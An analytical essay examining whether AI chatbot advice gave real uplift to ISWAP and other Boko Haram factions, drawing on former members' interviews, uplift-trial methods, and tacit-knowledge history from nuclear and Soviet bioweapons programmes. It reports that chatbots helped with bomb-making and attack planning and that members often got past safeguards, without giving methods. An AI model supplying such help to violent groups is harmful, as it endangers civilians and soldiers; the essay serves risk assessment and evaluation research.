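# Casualty tolerance, trial and error, and how much AI advice uplifts violent groups

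## Can accepting losses replace expertise? The claim and its terms

Commanders of the Islamic State West Africa Province (ISWAP), a faction of the Nigerian jihadist movement Boko Haram, reportedly asked an AI chatbot how motorcycles could jump the defensive trenches around a military base, and their fighters then practised the jump. Eighteen died in training and eight mastered it, according to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1624* (2026). Fighters reportedly crossed the trenches in a later assault.

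To teach this skill, an army would hire an instructor and would probably halt the course after the first death. ISWAP, if its former members' accounts are right, had a chatbot's instructions, some motorcycles and men it was prepared to lose. The case suggests the general claim that a group that accepts deaths in training can turn vague AI advice into working skill, because repeated attempts substitute for an expert's knowledge.

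The claim matters because people who test AI models for dangerous help usually picture a careful beginner who would not accept such losses. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) had 153 people with little laboratory experience work alone at biology tasks for eight weeks. The participants could try each task as often as they liked, but they had safety training first, and nobody expected them to risk their lives. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) also tested only biology novices, using tasks done on a computer. Companies focus on novices too. According to AAP's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks*, several strengthened their safeguards in 2025 because their tests could not rule out that new models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons.

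Researchers know that the volunteers in trials of AI uplift are stand-ins for attackers. For *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*, Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 people who run such trials. Nobody can recruit real attackers, so the trials use students, professionals or subject experts, whose motives and constraints differ from an attacker's. One difference, possibly a large one, is the willingness to die, or let others die, during trial and error.

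### The terms

A teenager who wants to learn a skateboard trick, and asks a chatbot how, can illustrate most of the vocabulary.

**Uplift** is the difference AI makes to what an actor can do, compared with the same actor using everything else available to it. What the actor could do without AI is the **baseline**. If the teenager goes from knowing nothing to landing the trick, the baseline is what the teenager would have achieved using just the videos, the older friend and practice at the skate park, and uplift is only what the chatbot added.

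Usage in the field is untidy. Kelly, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026), in *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation*, found that researchers at RAND, a US research institute, count any gain in human performance from access to AI, while the UK's AI Safety Institute keeps the word for help to bad actors with real-world harm. Anthropic uses it of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks without defining a method, and OpenAI has used it for changes in performance between versions of a model. The definition above is closest to that of Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, who are concerned with the increase in a person's ability to cause harm beyond what conventional tools already allow. They express it as a ratio:

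$$U = \frac{\text{HAI}}{\text{H}}$$

HAI is how well people perform with the AI, and H is how well they perform without it. If 10 people in 100 manage a task with ordinary tools and 15 in 100 manage it with AI, $U$, the ratio of HAI to H, is 1.5. If nobody manages it without AI, H is zero and the ratio becomes infinite, which Vaccaro and colleagues treat as a sign that someone incapable of the task has become capable of it.

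The ratio is easy to grasp but has no separate term for deaths or resources used. Suppose a group would have learned a skill without AI after thirty deaths, but with AI it learns the same skill after eighteen. If performance means only whether the group ends up with the skill, $U$ is 1.0 and the AI appears to have made no difference. ASIS International's *Terrorist Groups Use AI as a Battle Consultant* describes uplift as an improvement in capabilities or outcomes that does not need much greater resources. How far that description accounts for deaths depends on whether fighters count as a resource.

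The baseline is harder to get right than the arithmetic. Paskov and colleagues define a baseline as a reference point for comparing results across studies or over time, and distinguish it from the control condition, which is the comparison group within a single study. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes the usual design as giving one set of people the AI and the other existing tools such as internet search. But an armed group has more than a search engine, and its baseline should also include any foreign trainers, veteran commanders and experienced motorcycle mechanics it has.

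**Capability** means being able to do something reliably in real conditions. A teenager who has landed a skateboard trick once on smooth concrete doesn't have the capability until they can land it most times on a rough street.

**Trial and error** is repeated attempts in which the result of one changes the next, such as moving the back foot after each fall instead of trying the trick the same way fifty times. It depends on **feedback**, which is information from an attempt about whether it worked and why. A fall shows that the attempt failed, but it often takes a friend's phone video to show why.

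Some of what the skater needs is **explicit knowledge**, which one person can write down and another can follow, such as where the feet go and which part of the board to press. The rest is **tacit knowledge**, know-how that people use but have not put into words, or cannot. A good skater knows how hard to press and when, but if asked will probably say "you just feel it." In *Beyond the Internet*, Kenney (2010) made a similar distinction between terrorists' abstract technical knowledge and their practical know-how, and disputed the common view that the internet could train attackers who had neither training camps nor experience.

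**Casualty tolerance** is how many deaths and injuries among its own members a group will accept for a given purpose, which here is learning a skill. Parents who let a child skateboard accept bruises and perhaps a sprained wrist, but many would put the board away after a bad concussion. By the reported figures, ISWAP lost more than two members for every rider who learned to jump. Tolerance depends on both the group and its purpose, so a group may accept many deaths to learn one skill and refuse to risk anyone for another.

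### Information, a plan and a capability

Two steps lie between a chatbot answering a group's question and the group being able to do the task. Either can fail, so the answer alone doesn't show that the group can do it.

Information is a fact or an instruction, for example that a motorcycle can clear a gap of a certain width. A plan fits information to particular people, equipment and ground, and puts the steps in order. Those people have a capability when they can carry out the plan repeatedly under fire. The ISWAP fighters reportedly got the idea from a film and steps for their own motorcycles and trenches from a chatbot, and still lost eighteen people before they could rely on the jump.

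Much safety testing examines only the information a model provides. In red-teaming, testers try to draw harmful output from a model. Vaccaro and colleagues object that these exercises end as soon as such output appears, which leaves open whether a user could do anything with it. Benchmarks are standard sets of test questions that developers use to compare models. Hong and colleagues point out that those in biology were built around factual knowledge and short computer tasks, so they miss the hands-on skill that laboratory work requires.

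The claim about casualty tolerance is mostly about how a group turns a plan into a capability, so it could hold even if the advice is quite poor. Better advice, even if it scores well on a benchmark, might do little for a group whose main difficulty is its riders' practical skill.

### Losses in practice, in battle and in suicide attacks

Armed groups lose members in several ways, but only deaths that happen while practicing bear directly on the claim. The only thing a group may gain from such a death is a lesson.

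In battle, a group accepts losses to gain ground, capture weapons or defeat an enemy, and anything it learns is a by-product. HSToday's *ISIS-Backed Terror Group Using Major AI Tools to Plan Attacks* reports that one former fighter recalled sending 200 men into a fight and losing 60. His commanders may have learned from those losses, but they did not send the men in order to learn.

A long record of suicide bombings is weak evidence that a group would tolerate deadly training, and so are heavy losses at the front. In a suicide attack, the attacker's death is part of the method, and the group gets the attack in return. Commanders who would accept that exchange might well refuse to lose the same person in a rehearsal. The attacker also cannot come back and explain what went wrong, although others may watch.

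### Five premises

The claim holds for a given group and skill only if all of the following are true:

1. The AI gives the group a better starting point than it had.
2. Practice reveals what is wrong or missing in the advice.
3. The group can bear the failures.
4. Survivors keep the lesson and pass it on.
5. The group would not have got there as soon, or at all, without the AI.

Premises 1 to 4 describe a group that starts with AI advice and ends with a capability. Without premise 5, the group used a chatbot while it learned, but the chatbot provided no uplift.

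Incomplete or partly wrong steps still give a group a better starting point if they beat what its own people and a web search would have produced. Antonia Juelich, the Cambridge researcher whose interviews with former members are the source of the trench story, told AFP in eNCA's *From bombmaking to motorcycle tweaks* that jihadists already had the internet and experienced commanders. She thought the step-by-step instructions and the chance to ask specific questions were new. Premise 1 fails if the chatbot only repeated what someone in the camp knew, or if its mistakes left the first riders worse prepared than guesswork would have.

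Practice can correct advice only if someone can tell failures with different causes apart. Onlookers can learn from a rider who lands short, even if he dies. But if every failed jump looks the same to them, later failures teach them no more than the first did. Premise 2 would be doubtful if later riders did no better than earlier ones. It would also be doubtful if the successful riders had been good enough from the start, because practice would then have shown who was skilled without teaching anyone. Some of the feedback may also come through a chatbot. HSToday reported that former members told Juelich they used AI after attacks to review what had gone wrong.

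To bear its failures, a group needs commanders who will accept losses, replacements for the dead and injured, and remaining fighters who keep turning up. Desertions, an order to stop, or the death of people the group needed more than the skill would all count against premise 3. The deaths must also have been necessary for learning the skill. If the riders could have begun on a shallow ditch and reached the same standard with a few broken bones, then casualty tolerance saved the commanders the trouble of being careful but did not replace expertise.

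Premise 4 concerns **organisational learning**, the way a group acquires, interprets, spreads and stores knowledge so that it outlasts the members who gained it. RAND's *Knowing How Terrorist Groups Learn and Adapt Can Aid Counterterrorism Efforts* (2005) describes these four processes and stresses that a group has to preserve its capabilities when it loses members. In the trench case, the men who learned to jump were presumably the men who then rode at the base, so the skill may have died with them. If it did, and the next group of riders had to start again with the same losses, the premise would be false. Evidence that a second group learned faster, or lost fewer people, would support it.

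Premise 5 is the hardest of the five to test because it compares what happened with what would have happened without AI. The weak version is that the group learned the skill sooner with AI, and the strong version is that it would never have learned it otherwise. In the ratio, the strong version is the case where H is zero. A similar group that learned the same skill without AI, in about the same time, would be good evidence against both versions. Evidence that the group had the idea, the motorcycles and the willing riders for years, but succeeded only once it had the chatbot, would support the premise, though something else might have changed in the meantime. HSToday notes that Juelich did not measure how much AI improved Boko Haram's capabilities, and did not claim that it made otherwise impossible attacks possible.

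One of premises 1 and 5 can be true while the other is false. A chatbot may give a group a real head start that disappears after weeks of practice, because a group without the chatbot would have made the same mistakes, lost the same number of people and finished at about the same time.

### The rival reading

Some of the same former members describe AI as a way to avoid losses. One told Juelich, "Trial and error can kill you. AI gives you accuracy," as quoted in the Washington Examiner's *How Boko Haram adopted artificial intelligence* (2026). Aleke's *Boko Haram Used AI Chatbots To Build Bombs, Plan Attacks* attributes the remark to a former ISWAP commander. The fighter who recalled losing 60 men out of 200 said the group had learned with AI's help that sending only 20 sometimes makes sense. ASIS International reports that members used AI to build bombs that led to fewer deaths among their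 own members, and eNCA reports that they used it to study tactics with the same aim.

On this reading, AI replaces trial and error, whereas in the five premises trial and error fills the gaps in AI advice. One group can do both. ISWAP may have wanted fewer deaths and still accepted eighteen when the advice ran out. But the two readings differ on which groups should gain most. If willingness to lose people turns advice into skill, the groups least careful with their members' lives should gain the most from a given chatbot. If groups mainly use AI to save their members' lives, a small group that cannot spare anyone has at least as much reason to use it. Its uplift would then be largely in fighters who survive, which a test that counts only successful attempts would not measure.

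## What AI added for Boko Haram, according to former members

Nearly all the public evidence on how Boko Haram used AI comes from one researcher's interviews. Antonia Juelich leads work on international security at the Cambridge Programme on AI Science and Policy, which published her report, *"God has helped us, and so will AI"*, on 10 July 2026. HSToday reports that she held 57 face-to-face interviews in northeast Nigeria with 27 people who had left one of the movement's two factions. Earlier researchers on jihadists and AI had mostly studied propaganda, which they could collect online.

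The interviews are good evidence for premise 1, that AI gave the group a better starting point, at least for some tasks. They are much weaker evidence for premise 5, that without AI the group would have made the same progress later or not at all.

### Who spoke to Juelich

The former members included mid-level commanders and technical specialists who were last involved in 2024, according to ADF Magazine. Juelich had worked on Boko Haram for almost a decade, but she says in the Maryland Coordination and Analysis Center's *How jihadist groups like Boko Haram use AI for acts of terror* (2026) that getting people to talk still took a lot of trust.

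Published dates for the interviews differ. Small Wars Journal's *Is AI Moving From Propaganda to Operations in Terrorist Organizations?* (2026) puts most of them in 2023 and 2024, but Juelich (2026), in *Terrorists Aren't Waiting for AI Safety to Catch Up*, dates them to summer 2025 and early 2026. The former members were describing the earlier years, though eNCA reports that one of them could speak about AI use as late as 2025. Those who described their first lesson with a chatbot were therefore often recalling something from two years before, when chatbots were much weaker than the ones available now.

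Juelich told Al Jazeera that roughly ten of the 27 former members discussed the use of AI (the article appears as Dominican Republic Post's *‘Just ask Grok’*, 2026). The low number is not very surprising, because the factions kept ordinary fighters away from the tools. Some of the findings therefore rest on ten people or fewer, and the most famous story may rest on one.

Former militants also have reasons to distort their accounts. A former bomb-maker may find it easier to credit AI than to dwell on his own skill, and some fighters may make their old unit sound more impressive than it was when talking to a foreign researcher. Dexter Ingram, a former US counterterrorism official, calls the evidence "field testimony, not server logs" and says it contains no proof that the fighters became measurably more lethal (Ingram, in *The Handler Was the App*).

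Former members of two rival factions, trained by different contacts, described much the same arrangements. They also volunteered details that do not flatter the group, such as wrong answers and men killed during practice. This makes their claim that both factions set up AI teams and used them a great deal credible. Even an honest fighter with a good memory would find it harder to know how much better the factions fought as a result.

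### Trainers, laptops and AI units

Former ISWAP members said that foreign operatives linked to Islamic State introduced them to AI. *Boko Haram exploited US and Chinese AI chatbots for attacks* (Chow, 2026) describes a session in 2023 or 2024 at which dozens of members sat around a big screen while visitors they called "the white guys" coached them. One former commander said it was the first time he had seen the logo of OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT. In another account, 30 to 50 leaders and selected fighters from across ISWAP's territory attended a single session. The trainers supplied laptops, set up accounts and helped members online after leaving.

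Both factions then set up units of engineers, weapons specialists and bomb-makers to run the tools. The units had five to 20 people, according to ASIS International, although one former JAS commander told Juelich about a unit of 23 that worked in a solar-powered room. Ordinary fighters took their questions to a commander or a unit member, who asked the chatbot and passed back the answer.

In a podcast with the terrorism scholars Daniel Byman and Tricia Bacon, Juelich said this is because Boko Haram holds many of its foot soldiers by coercion and does not trust them (Byman, Bacon and Juelich (2026), in *How Terrorist Groups are Using Artificial Intelligence*). It restricts their phones and internet access for the same reason.

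The factions staffed the units with some of their most knowledgeable people, rather than giving beginners a chatbot and letting them crash until they learned. This fits poorly with the idea that losses can substitute for expertise. The chatbots sometimes made things up, and knowledgeable users had some chance of spotting a bad answer. "Sometimes we still have to supplement with our brain," Juelich recalled them saying.

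Former members also thought their main limitation was a shortage of technical experts and people skilled at using AI. If ISWAP could have made up for missing expertise by accepting more deaths, its members would have had less reason to complain about the shortage.

The people who took the risk also ranked below those who got the advice. In the trench case, commanders consulted the chatbot, and lower-ranking fighters rode the motorcycles.

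### What they asked for

Captured weapons provide the clearest before-and-after comparison. Boko Haram takes much of its equipment from army bases, so it often ends up with weapons that nobody in the camp knows how to use or repair. Juelich said on the podcast that members used to contact Islamic State operatives and wait for a reply or for a trainer to visit. Later, they brought the weapon back to camp and a commander asked a chatbot. By the members' account, the chatbot gave much the same kind of help as before, but immediately.

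They also asked about tactics, including how to respond when the army changed its methods and how to coordinate smaller groups of fighters. Other common subjects were logistics and keeping communications secret.

Explosives are the most worrying use. Former members of both factions described AI help with bombs, and some said the results were more powerful. The companies' safeguards should have stopped such requests and sometimes did, but members said they could often get past them. Bomb-makers often kept a laptop beside them and went back to the chatbot whenever they ran into a problem, according to the Dominican Republic Post version of Al Jazeera's story. This resembles the trial and error in the general claim, where failed attempts make up for what the chatbot leaves out, except that here the chatbot seems to have helped explain the failures.

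Juelich heard of people who apparently followed a chatbot's instructions and died while experimenting with explosives. She could not tell whether the instructions were wrong or the people had carried them out badly. If the survivors couldn't tell either, they would not have known whether to distrust the chatbot or follow its instructions more carefully.

### The trench jump

The Decoder's *Terrorist groups are using every major AI chatbot for attack planning* attributes the motorcycle story to Munzir, a former ISWAP commander. The story begins with an attack on a military base that failed because a trench stopped the riders.

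The idea of jumping came from a film in which motorcycles jumped over bridges. The group gave the chatbot the distance they had to clear and, according to a former commander quoted by Arise News, "information like which motorcycles we use." It replied with steps to follow. The group's mechanics altered the motorcycles to improve their speed and acceleration, and then the riders practised.

The AI seems to have turned a film stunt into a plan, but it supplied neither the idea nor the skill. When the mechanics altered the motorcycles, they may have relied on the chatbot's advice, their own knowledge of engines, or both. It is also unclear how good the advice was, since bad steps would have killed people, and so would good steps followed by unskilled riders.

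#### What the eighteen deaths can show

Eighteen deaths and eight successes mean that at least 26 people trained. The real total is unknown, because other riders may have been injured, given up, or survived without getting good enough. The death rate would be 69% if only 26 people trained and 18% if 100 did.

The number of attempts per rider is also unknown, and it matters more. If the 26 riders made 52 jumps between them, about one jump in three was fatal and the average rider had two tries. The eight who succeeded were then probably good riders already, or lucky, and the training mostly identified them. If the 26 made 2,600 jumps, about one in 144 was fatal and the average rider had a hundred tries in which to improve, which is trial and error in the full sense.

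Ingram writes that the riders dug their own practice trenches and filled them with broken glass and fire. If that is right, the group added much of the danger itself. A rider who falls short over an empty ditch may break a leg, but he can try again in two months. Perhaps the commanders wanted to prepare the riders for the fear they would feel at a real base, but ISWAP didn't need an instructor to think of starting with an empty ditch. The deaths would then be strong evidence that ISWAP tolerated casualties, but weak evidence that learning without an expert caused them.

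#### Kukawa, and what counts as success

Munzir's story ends with a second assault, in which the riders cleared the trenches. The AI Incident Database provisionally dates this assault to 25 November 2024, when ISWAP fighters on motorcycles attacked Kukawa, a town in northeast Nigeria. Its editor made the match because *Blueprint*, a Nigerian newspaper, reported at the time that the attackers crossed defensive trenches.

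The newspaper report on Kukawa plausibly matches Munzir's account of the second assault, but the evidence is weak. The report does not mention AI, but this means little because the defenders had no way of knowing how the attackers had trained. A more serious problem is that attackers can cross a trench without jumping it, so a report of a crossing does not confirm a jump. If Munzir was describing a different battle, his account of the assault has no outside support.

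If it was the right battle, ISWAP lost. Officials said the attackers crossed the trenches before the defenders repelled them, and in the newspaper's headline the state governor, Babagana Zulum, praises the military for a decisive defeat of Boko Haram. Ingram writes that the riders "took the base", but no other account supports this. The official version also deserves some caution, because governors have an incentive to announce victories.

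The claim about casualty tolerance does not require that ISWAP won the battle. The men died learning to cross a trench, and if riders then crossed one under fire, the training did what the commanders wanted. It is less certain that ISWAP gained a lasting capability. A former member told Juelich that "the next time we attacked, we could jump", which describes a single attack. Juelich said on the podcast that trenches had been an obstacle and then no longer were. That implies a lasting change, but the story as told includes only one successful crossing.

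### AI as a way to lose fewer men

Juelich was discussing explosives on the podcast when she quoted the commander's remark that trial and error can kill you. That may explain why the remark seems to contradict the trench story. An error in bomb-making may harm one of the group's few specialists, whereas the trench training put riders at risk. ISWAP could reasonably have wanted accurate advice to protect its specialists while accepting losses among its riders.

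Unlike learning to jump, the change from sending 200 fighters to sometimes sending 20 took no practice. Commanders only had to accept the advice, but it could still have saved many lives. If 60 men out of 200 die, a party of 20 would lose six at the same rate. That is 54 fewer deaths in one attack, three times the number who died learning to jump, even if the chatbot did nothing to make each fighter safer. This assumes that 20 men could do the job.

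A commander might also draw this lesson himself after losing 60 men. The chatbot may have made the point sooner or more persuasively than a subordinate could have. Juelich accepts that reductions in the group's own casualties are very hard to quantify.

ISWAP's commanders could have seen even the trench training as a way of saving lives. Ingram says that fighters had been dying at the trenches in earlier attacks. If ISWAP meant to keep attacking such bases anyway, a commander might have expected to lose more than eighteen men in the ditches without the jump. On that view, the training moved some deaths from the trenches to the practice ground, and ISWAP did not need an unusual tolerance for casualties to learn from it.

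### Would they have managed without it?

Juelich did not claim that AI enabled otherwise impossible attacks, but one passage that ASIS International quotes from her report seems to go further. She wrote that several improvements from AI, in areas such as recruitment, intelligence and communication, together made possible coordinated drone attacks at several sites that would have been "impossible with any single enhancement alone". The two statements are consistent if she meant that one improvement would not have been enough without the others. That leaves open whether the group could have made the same improvements without AI.

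For captured weapons, the weak version of premise 5 looks sound. Without AI, the group had to message an expert and wait for a reply, so AI gave it similar help sooner. The amount of time saved is unknown, but the group can't use a broken weapon until someone can repair it. This gain didn't require any deaths, so casualty tolerance didn't contribute to it.

The former members' accounts of weaponised drones are the best evidence that AI made the difference. They told Juelich that ISWAP had long experimented with the drones, searched the internet and received foreign help, but that AI's specific answers finally let it master the skill.

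The drone story might look the same if the chatbot was merely the last source of help. By then ISWAP had been experimenting for months or years, and people tend to credit the last help they received and forget how much earlier help contributed. The story would be much stronger evidence for the chatbot's value if someone could name a specific problem and show that the group failed to solve it with the trainers and the web, then solved it with the chatbot.

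Bacon said on the podcast that Al-Shabaab, a jihadist group fighting the government in Somalia, has been trying to develop drones with help from the Houthis, the armed movement that controls much of Yemen. Al-Shabaab members received instruction in Yemen and are now teaching others. Bacon thought the group was somewhat behind Boko Haram in using AI, partly because a heavy US air campaign makes its members wary of phones and the internet. Its progress would make a useful comparison, since its members seem to be getting from human trainers the help that former ISWAP members say they got from chatbots. But the two groups face different enemies, and nobody has compared how long each took or how many people each lost.

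The foreign trainers complicate every comparison of Boko Haram before and after AI. Juelich thinks that jihadist groups share knowledge of AI through the same routes they have long used to share weapons skills, drone knowledge and tactics. If so, ISWAP got its chatbots at around the same time, and from the same network, as other kinds of instruction, and any of these could have led to an improvement in 2024. She said on the podcast that even when a group becomes more powerful, too many other things have changed to say clearly that AI was the cause.

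The trench jump is the weakest of these cases for premise 5. People have jumped motorcycles over gaps for entertainment for generations, and anyone with an internet connection can find videos of them doing it and explaining how. Asking how to do it is also fairly innocent; Juelich told AFP that the question is not necessarily nefarious, unlike asking about explosives. ISWAP had the film, the mechanics, the motorcycles and the men, and its commanders could very likely have learned the jump without the chatbot. It probably spared them some searching and guesswork, and may have prevented a few riders' deaths.

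Better evidence may exist. If AI companies can identify the factions' accounts, they could have records of what the factions asked and what answers they got. Intelligence agencies may know what the trainers taught. Rebecca Hersman, a national security expert, told the Washington Examiner that such information is held in different places and that nobody can combine it. She has proposed a centre where cleared officials and company representatives could share it, and said of Juelich's interviews that "sitting alone, it's not perfect". OpenAI and Anthropic, which makes Claude, described their safeguards to the newspaper but did not say what Boko Haram had asked.

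### Other violent actors

For cases elsewhere, DW quotes an expert who told a UK parliamentary inquiry that court filings increasingly contain logs of chats in which suspects ask for bomb-making instructions, encouragement or justifications. These logs are better evidence of what someone asked than a person's memory is, but they don't show what the suspect could have done without the answers, and many suspects never get as far as trying.

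Ingram reports that by July 2026, Tech Against Terrorism, which tracks extremists' use of technology, had recorded more than 30 public cases in which AI acted as an operational assistant to terrorism or mass violence. It linked these cases to more than 70 deaths. The count would include an attack's deaths even if the attacker could have found most of the chatbot's answers on the first page of a web search. Broekaert and Webber studied documented plots that involved commercial AI tools and found a marked increase during 2025, according to Small Wars Journal. In their cases, AI sped up learning, research and planning. Some of the increase could be because far more people were using chatbots by then.

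DW also notes that security agencies often don't release details of how someone used AI, and those details can matter a lot. A man suspected of starting the 2025 Pacific Palisades fire in California had used ChatGPT to make images of burning cities and had asked it about legal responsibility for a fire caused by a cigarette. Neither request would have helped him start a fire.

Most of these cases cannot be used to test the claim about casualty tolerance. A lone attacker cannot learn from eighteen fatal mistakes, because the first would kill him. Testing the claim requires an organisation with people to spare, time to practise and somewhere to do it. Boko Haram has all of these, so assessing the claim depends heavily on a few conversations in northeast Nigeria.

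### How much difference experts think AI makes

Most of the specialists who have commented on AI and terrorism expect gradual change. The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, predicts in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Terrorism* that the effect will be "cumulative rather than revolutionary". It expects terrorists to rely on commercial and open-source tools and to use them as opportunities arise. According to Harmouch's summary in *Al‑Qaida and the Islamic State are both adopting AI* (2026), CSIS mainly argues that AI makes existing tactics cheaper, faster and easier and may not create a new kind of terrorism. CSIS also points out, in Ingram's paraphrase, that violence is hard. Amateurs fail because they panic, run out of money or have nobody they can trust, and a chatbot solves none of these problems.

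Alarm about AI can be overdone even if the danger is real. Broekaert and Clarke wrote an essay on the limits of what they call the pandemonium narrative, but they still describe AI as a novel and dangerous tool that Salafi-jihadists can weaponise.

On the podcast with Byman and colleagues, Bacon put the improvement at 5% or 10% in various areas for some organisations, and perhaps 20% at most. In the ratio from the previous section, that is a $U$ between 1.05 and 1.2. These are an expert's impressions, and she did not say what one would measure to check them, but they show roughly what "incremental" means to someone who studies these groups closely.

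Juelich agrees that most of what we see now is a series of efficiency gains, but she thinks small gains across many activities compound and can bring a group to the point of solving a problem that used to defeat it. The arithmetic supports this if the gains are real. Suppose an operation has five stages, each of which must succeed, and each has a 50% chance. The operation works about 3% of the time. Raising each stage's chance by a tenth, to 55%, makes it work about 5% of the time, a relative gain of about 61% because $1.1^5 \approx 1.61$. But if one stage, such as a rider landing a jump, is much harder than the rest and AI doesn't help with it, improving the other four may not help much.

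She also objects to the way people use the word "new". Weaponised drones were new to ISWAP in 2024, although other forces had already used them in war. She fears that analysts who wait for something no army has ever done will start worrying far too late. She is surely right, because the baseline that matters is what the group itself could already do.

Hersman takes a similar view to Juelich. She said her own research also shows terrorists using AI less for futuristic weapons than for what she calls operational assistance, such as surveillance, choosing targets and basic guidance on bombs. These uses are unsophisticated, but she thinks they can remove long-standing obstacles for terrorists, and she wants governments to look for the pattern before the uses become more ambitious.

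None of these positions depends on casualty tolerance, and Bacon worries about other characteristics of groups. She asks whether new organisations built around AI from the start will develop faster than older ones with established ways of working. Such a group would have few veterans to learn from, so AI might add a lot to its baseline, but it would probably also have few members to lose. For the worst cases, she thinks of Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult that attacked the Tokyo subway with sarin in 1995; the American bomber Ted Kaczynski; and al-Qaeda's experiments in its camps in the 1990s. They worry her because they already had the intent and some scientific ability.

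## What advice leaves out: tacit knowledge

Good instructions for ISWAP's trench jump can cover how fast to approach and where the rider should put his weight, but he can't get the balance he needs from reading them. They may also leave out something so obvious to experienced riders that none of them thought to write it down.

Michael Polanyi, an émigré chemist in mid-twentieth-century Britain, called this missing part tacit knowledge and summed it up by saying "we can know more than we can tell". Dennis explains in *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD* that Polanyi had a political reason for caring about it. He feared that governments would take control of research, as he thought Nazi Germany and Stalin's Russia had. If much of what scientists know is personal, a ministry cannot possess it and so cannot sensibly direct their work.

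The idea of tacit knowledge is useful regardless of Polanyi's politics. In the 1930s, physicists who wanted to build a cyclotron, an early particle accelerator, could read the many papers that its inventor's group at Berkeley had published, but they often still needed help from one of the inventor's students.

### Three reasons why something goes unsaid

The sociologist Harry Collins began studying tacit knowledge before he had heard of Polanyi. He recalls in *Analysing Tacit Knowledge* that a referee told him his subject already had a name. His 1974 paper described how scientists learned to build a new kind of laser, which seemed to him more like learning a language than gathering facts. The laser builders needed contact with someone who already had the knowledge, but much of it was ordinary information that had not reached them.

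Collins later divided tacit knowledge into relational, somatic and collective kinds, which differ in why nobody has put the knowledge into words. The three usually occur together, and they feel alike to a person who lacks them, because the way to learn each seems to be spending time with someone who has it.

*Relational* tacit knowledge could be put into words but hasn't been. The person who has it may be keeping it secret, or may not realise that the learner needs to hear it, which Collins calls "mismatched saliences". A friend teaching a skateboard trick may never mention how tightly he screws down his axles, because he has always set up his boards the same way.

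A chatbot can often supply this, because its training text comes from many skateboarders, some of whom mentioned the axles, and the learner can keep asking questions. It can't pass on what nobody wrote down. A teenager practising alone might also work it out, but perhaps only after weeks of thinking the problem was his feet. The friend would be the fastest source, since a skilled skateboarder could spot the problem in a minute by standing on the board.

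*Somatic* tacit knowledge is in the body, like balance on a bicycle. Collins thinks that science could in principle explain it, but the explanation would be little help to someone learning to ride. A physicist can write down how far to turn the handlebars for a given lean, but a beginner would fall before finishing the calculation. A chatbot can describe the movement and suggest exercises, and an instructor can correct the learner's posture and choose an easier slope, but the learner still has to practise. People can do that alone, though in some activities they may be killed before they learn.

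This is a problem for the idea that a group can gain skill by tolerating deaths. Practice trains the rider's own body, so if he dies, his skill is lost. Onlookers may learn that he approached too slowly and tell the next rider, but that is relational knowledge, and it doesn't improve their own balance. Deadly attempts can therefore reveal things an instructor would have mentioned, but to build bodily skill a group needs riders who survive their falls and try again.

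*Collective* tacit knowledge belongs to a community, and individuals have it only by taking part. Taber (2013), in *Personal or Collective Knowledge*, reports that Collins compares the brains of people in a society to the connected neurones in one brain. Collins's example is a master baker. A machine can do much of the baker's work, but how far a loaf may depart from the ideal before it counts as bad depends on what other people accept.

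Writing years before ChatGPT, Collins saw no way to make this sort of knowledge explicit by building gradually on the science of the time, though he allowed that some genius might manage it. Chatbots have since learned a good deal of social judgement from text and can usually tell whether a letter is rude, so his doubt looks weaker as a claim about machines in general. It holds up better for the habits of a particular workshop, which few people have ever described. A person practising alone can't acquire those habits, and one visiting expert brings only some of them.

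Collective knowledge hardly matters for the trench jump, because the riders only had to reach the other side and didn't have to meet anyone's standards of style. It matters much more when dozens of specialists have to coordinate their work.

### Weapons programmes that already had the plans

Tacit knowledge exists in people, so it can die with them. Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi (1995) conclude in *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* that if design work stopped and no new generation learned the craft, nuclear weapons would have been uninvented in a qualified sense, because anyone who wanted them back would partly have to reinvent them.

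Their evidence includes two attempts by very well-informed teams to copy an atomic bomb. In June 1945 the physicist Klaus Fuchs gave the Soviet Union a sketch, measurements and a detailed description of the bomb that his American and British colleagues were about to test. Soviet physicists were among the best in Europe, and Stalin gave the work top priority. But MacKenzie and Spinardi recount in *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?* that the copy took four years, slightly longer than the original. Britain also took longer than the Americans had when it tried to copy the same bomb, even though several of its scientists had worked on the original.

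Missing skill can't account for all of that time, because the Soviet Union was also building a nuclear industry in a country the war had wrecked. Dennis gives a case without this complication. In 1952 the United States set up a second weapons laboratory, Livermore, whose designers could read everything the first had written down. Their first two tests failed, and one explosion was too weak to bring down the test tower. But the designers had deliberately tried something new, so their failures show the difficulty of inventing as well as copying.

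Even writers who treat tacit knowledge as a serious obstacle accept that people can get over it without a teacher, which supports the claim about casualty tolerance. MacKenzie and Spinardi write that for some scientific procedures, even an experienced scientist needs "either face-to-face instruction or protracted trial and error". Dennis thinks that a lack of tacit knowledge probably won't stop an illicit programme, but will make it fail more often at the start, cost more and take longer. ISWAP may have accepted the loss of riders in place of the money and years a government would spend.

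The comparison is limited because Soviet physicists already knew a great deal when they began, so they could learn from a failed test. A group with neither a teacher nor that background may need many more failures to learn the same thing, if it learns it at all.

In biology, the argument rests heavily on a Soviet factory at Stepnogorsk in Kazakhstan. A Russian institute had designed an anthrax weapon and sent the factory extensive protocols and samples. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley writes in *Rethinking the De-skilling Narrative in AI and Biological Weapons Policy* that the factory still needed five years to produce it. The staff could not fill the gaps in their knowledge until a team from the institute came to work beside them. Adapting the protocol to local conditions took three more years of experiments, and the result differed from the Russian original. NCEEER's *Analyzing Knowledge Production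 in Soviet Bioweapons Development*, which examines a former Soviet plant in Kazakhstan, also finds that money, recipes and equipment were not enough.

Visiting experts at Stepnogorsk supplied what the documents had left out, but they couldn't know in advance how the process would behave in a different factory, so experiments were still necessary. The claim about casualty tolerance relies on trial and error as a substitute for expertise, but this factory needed both.

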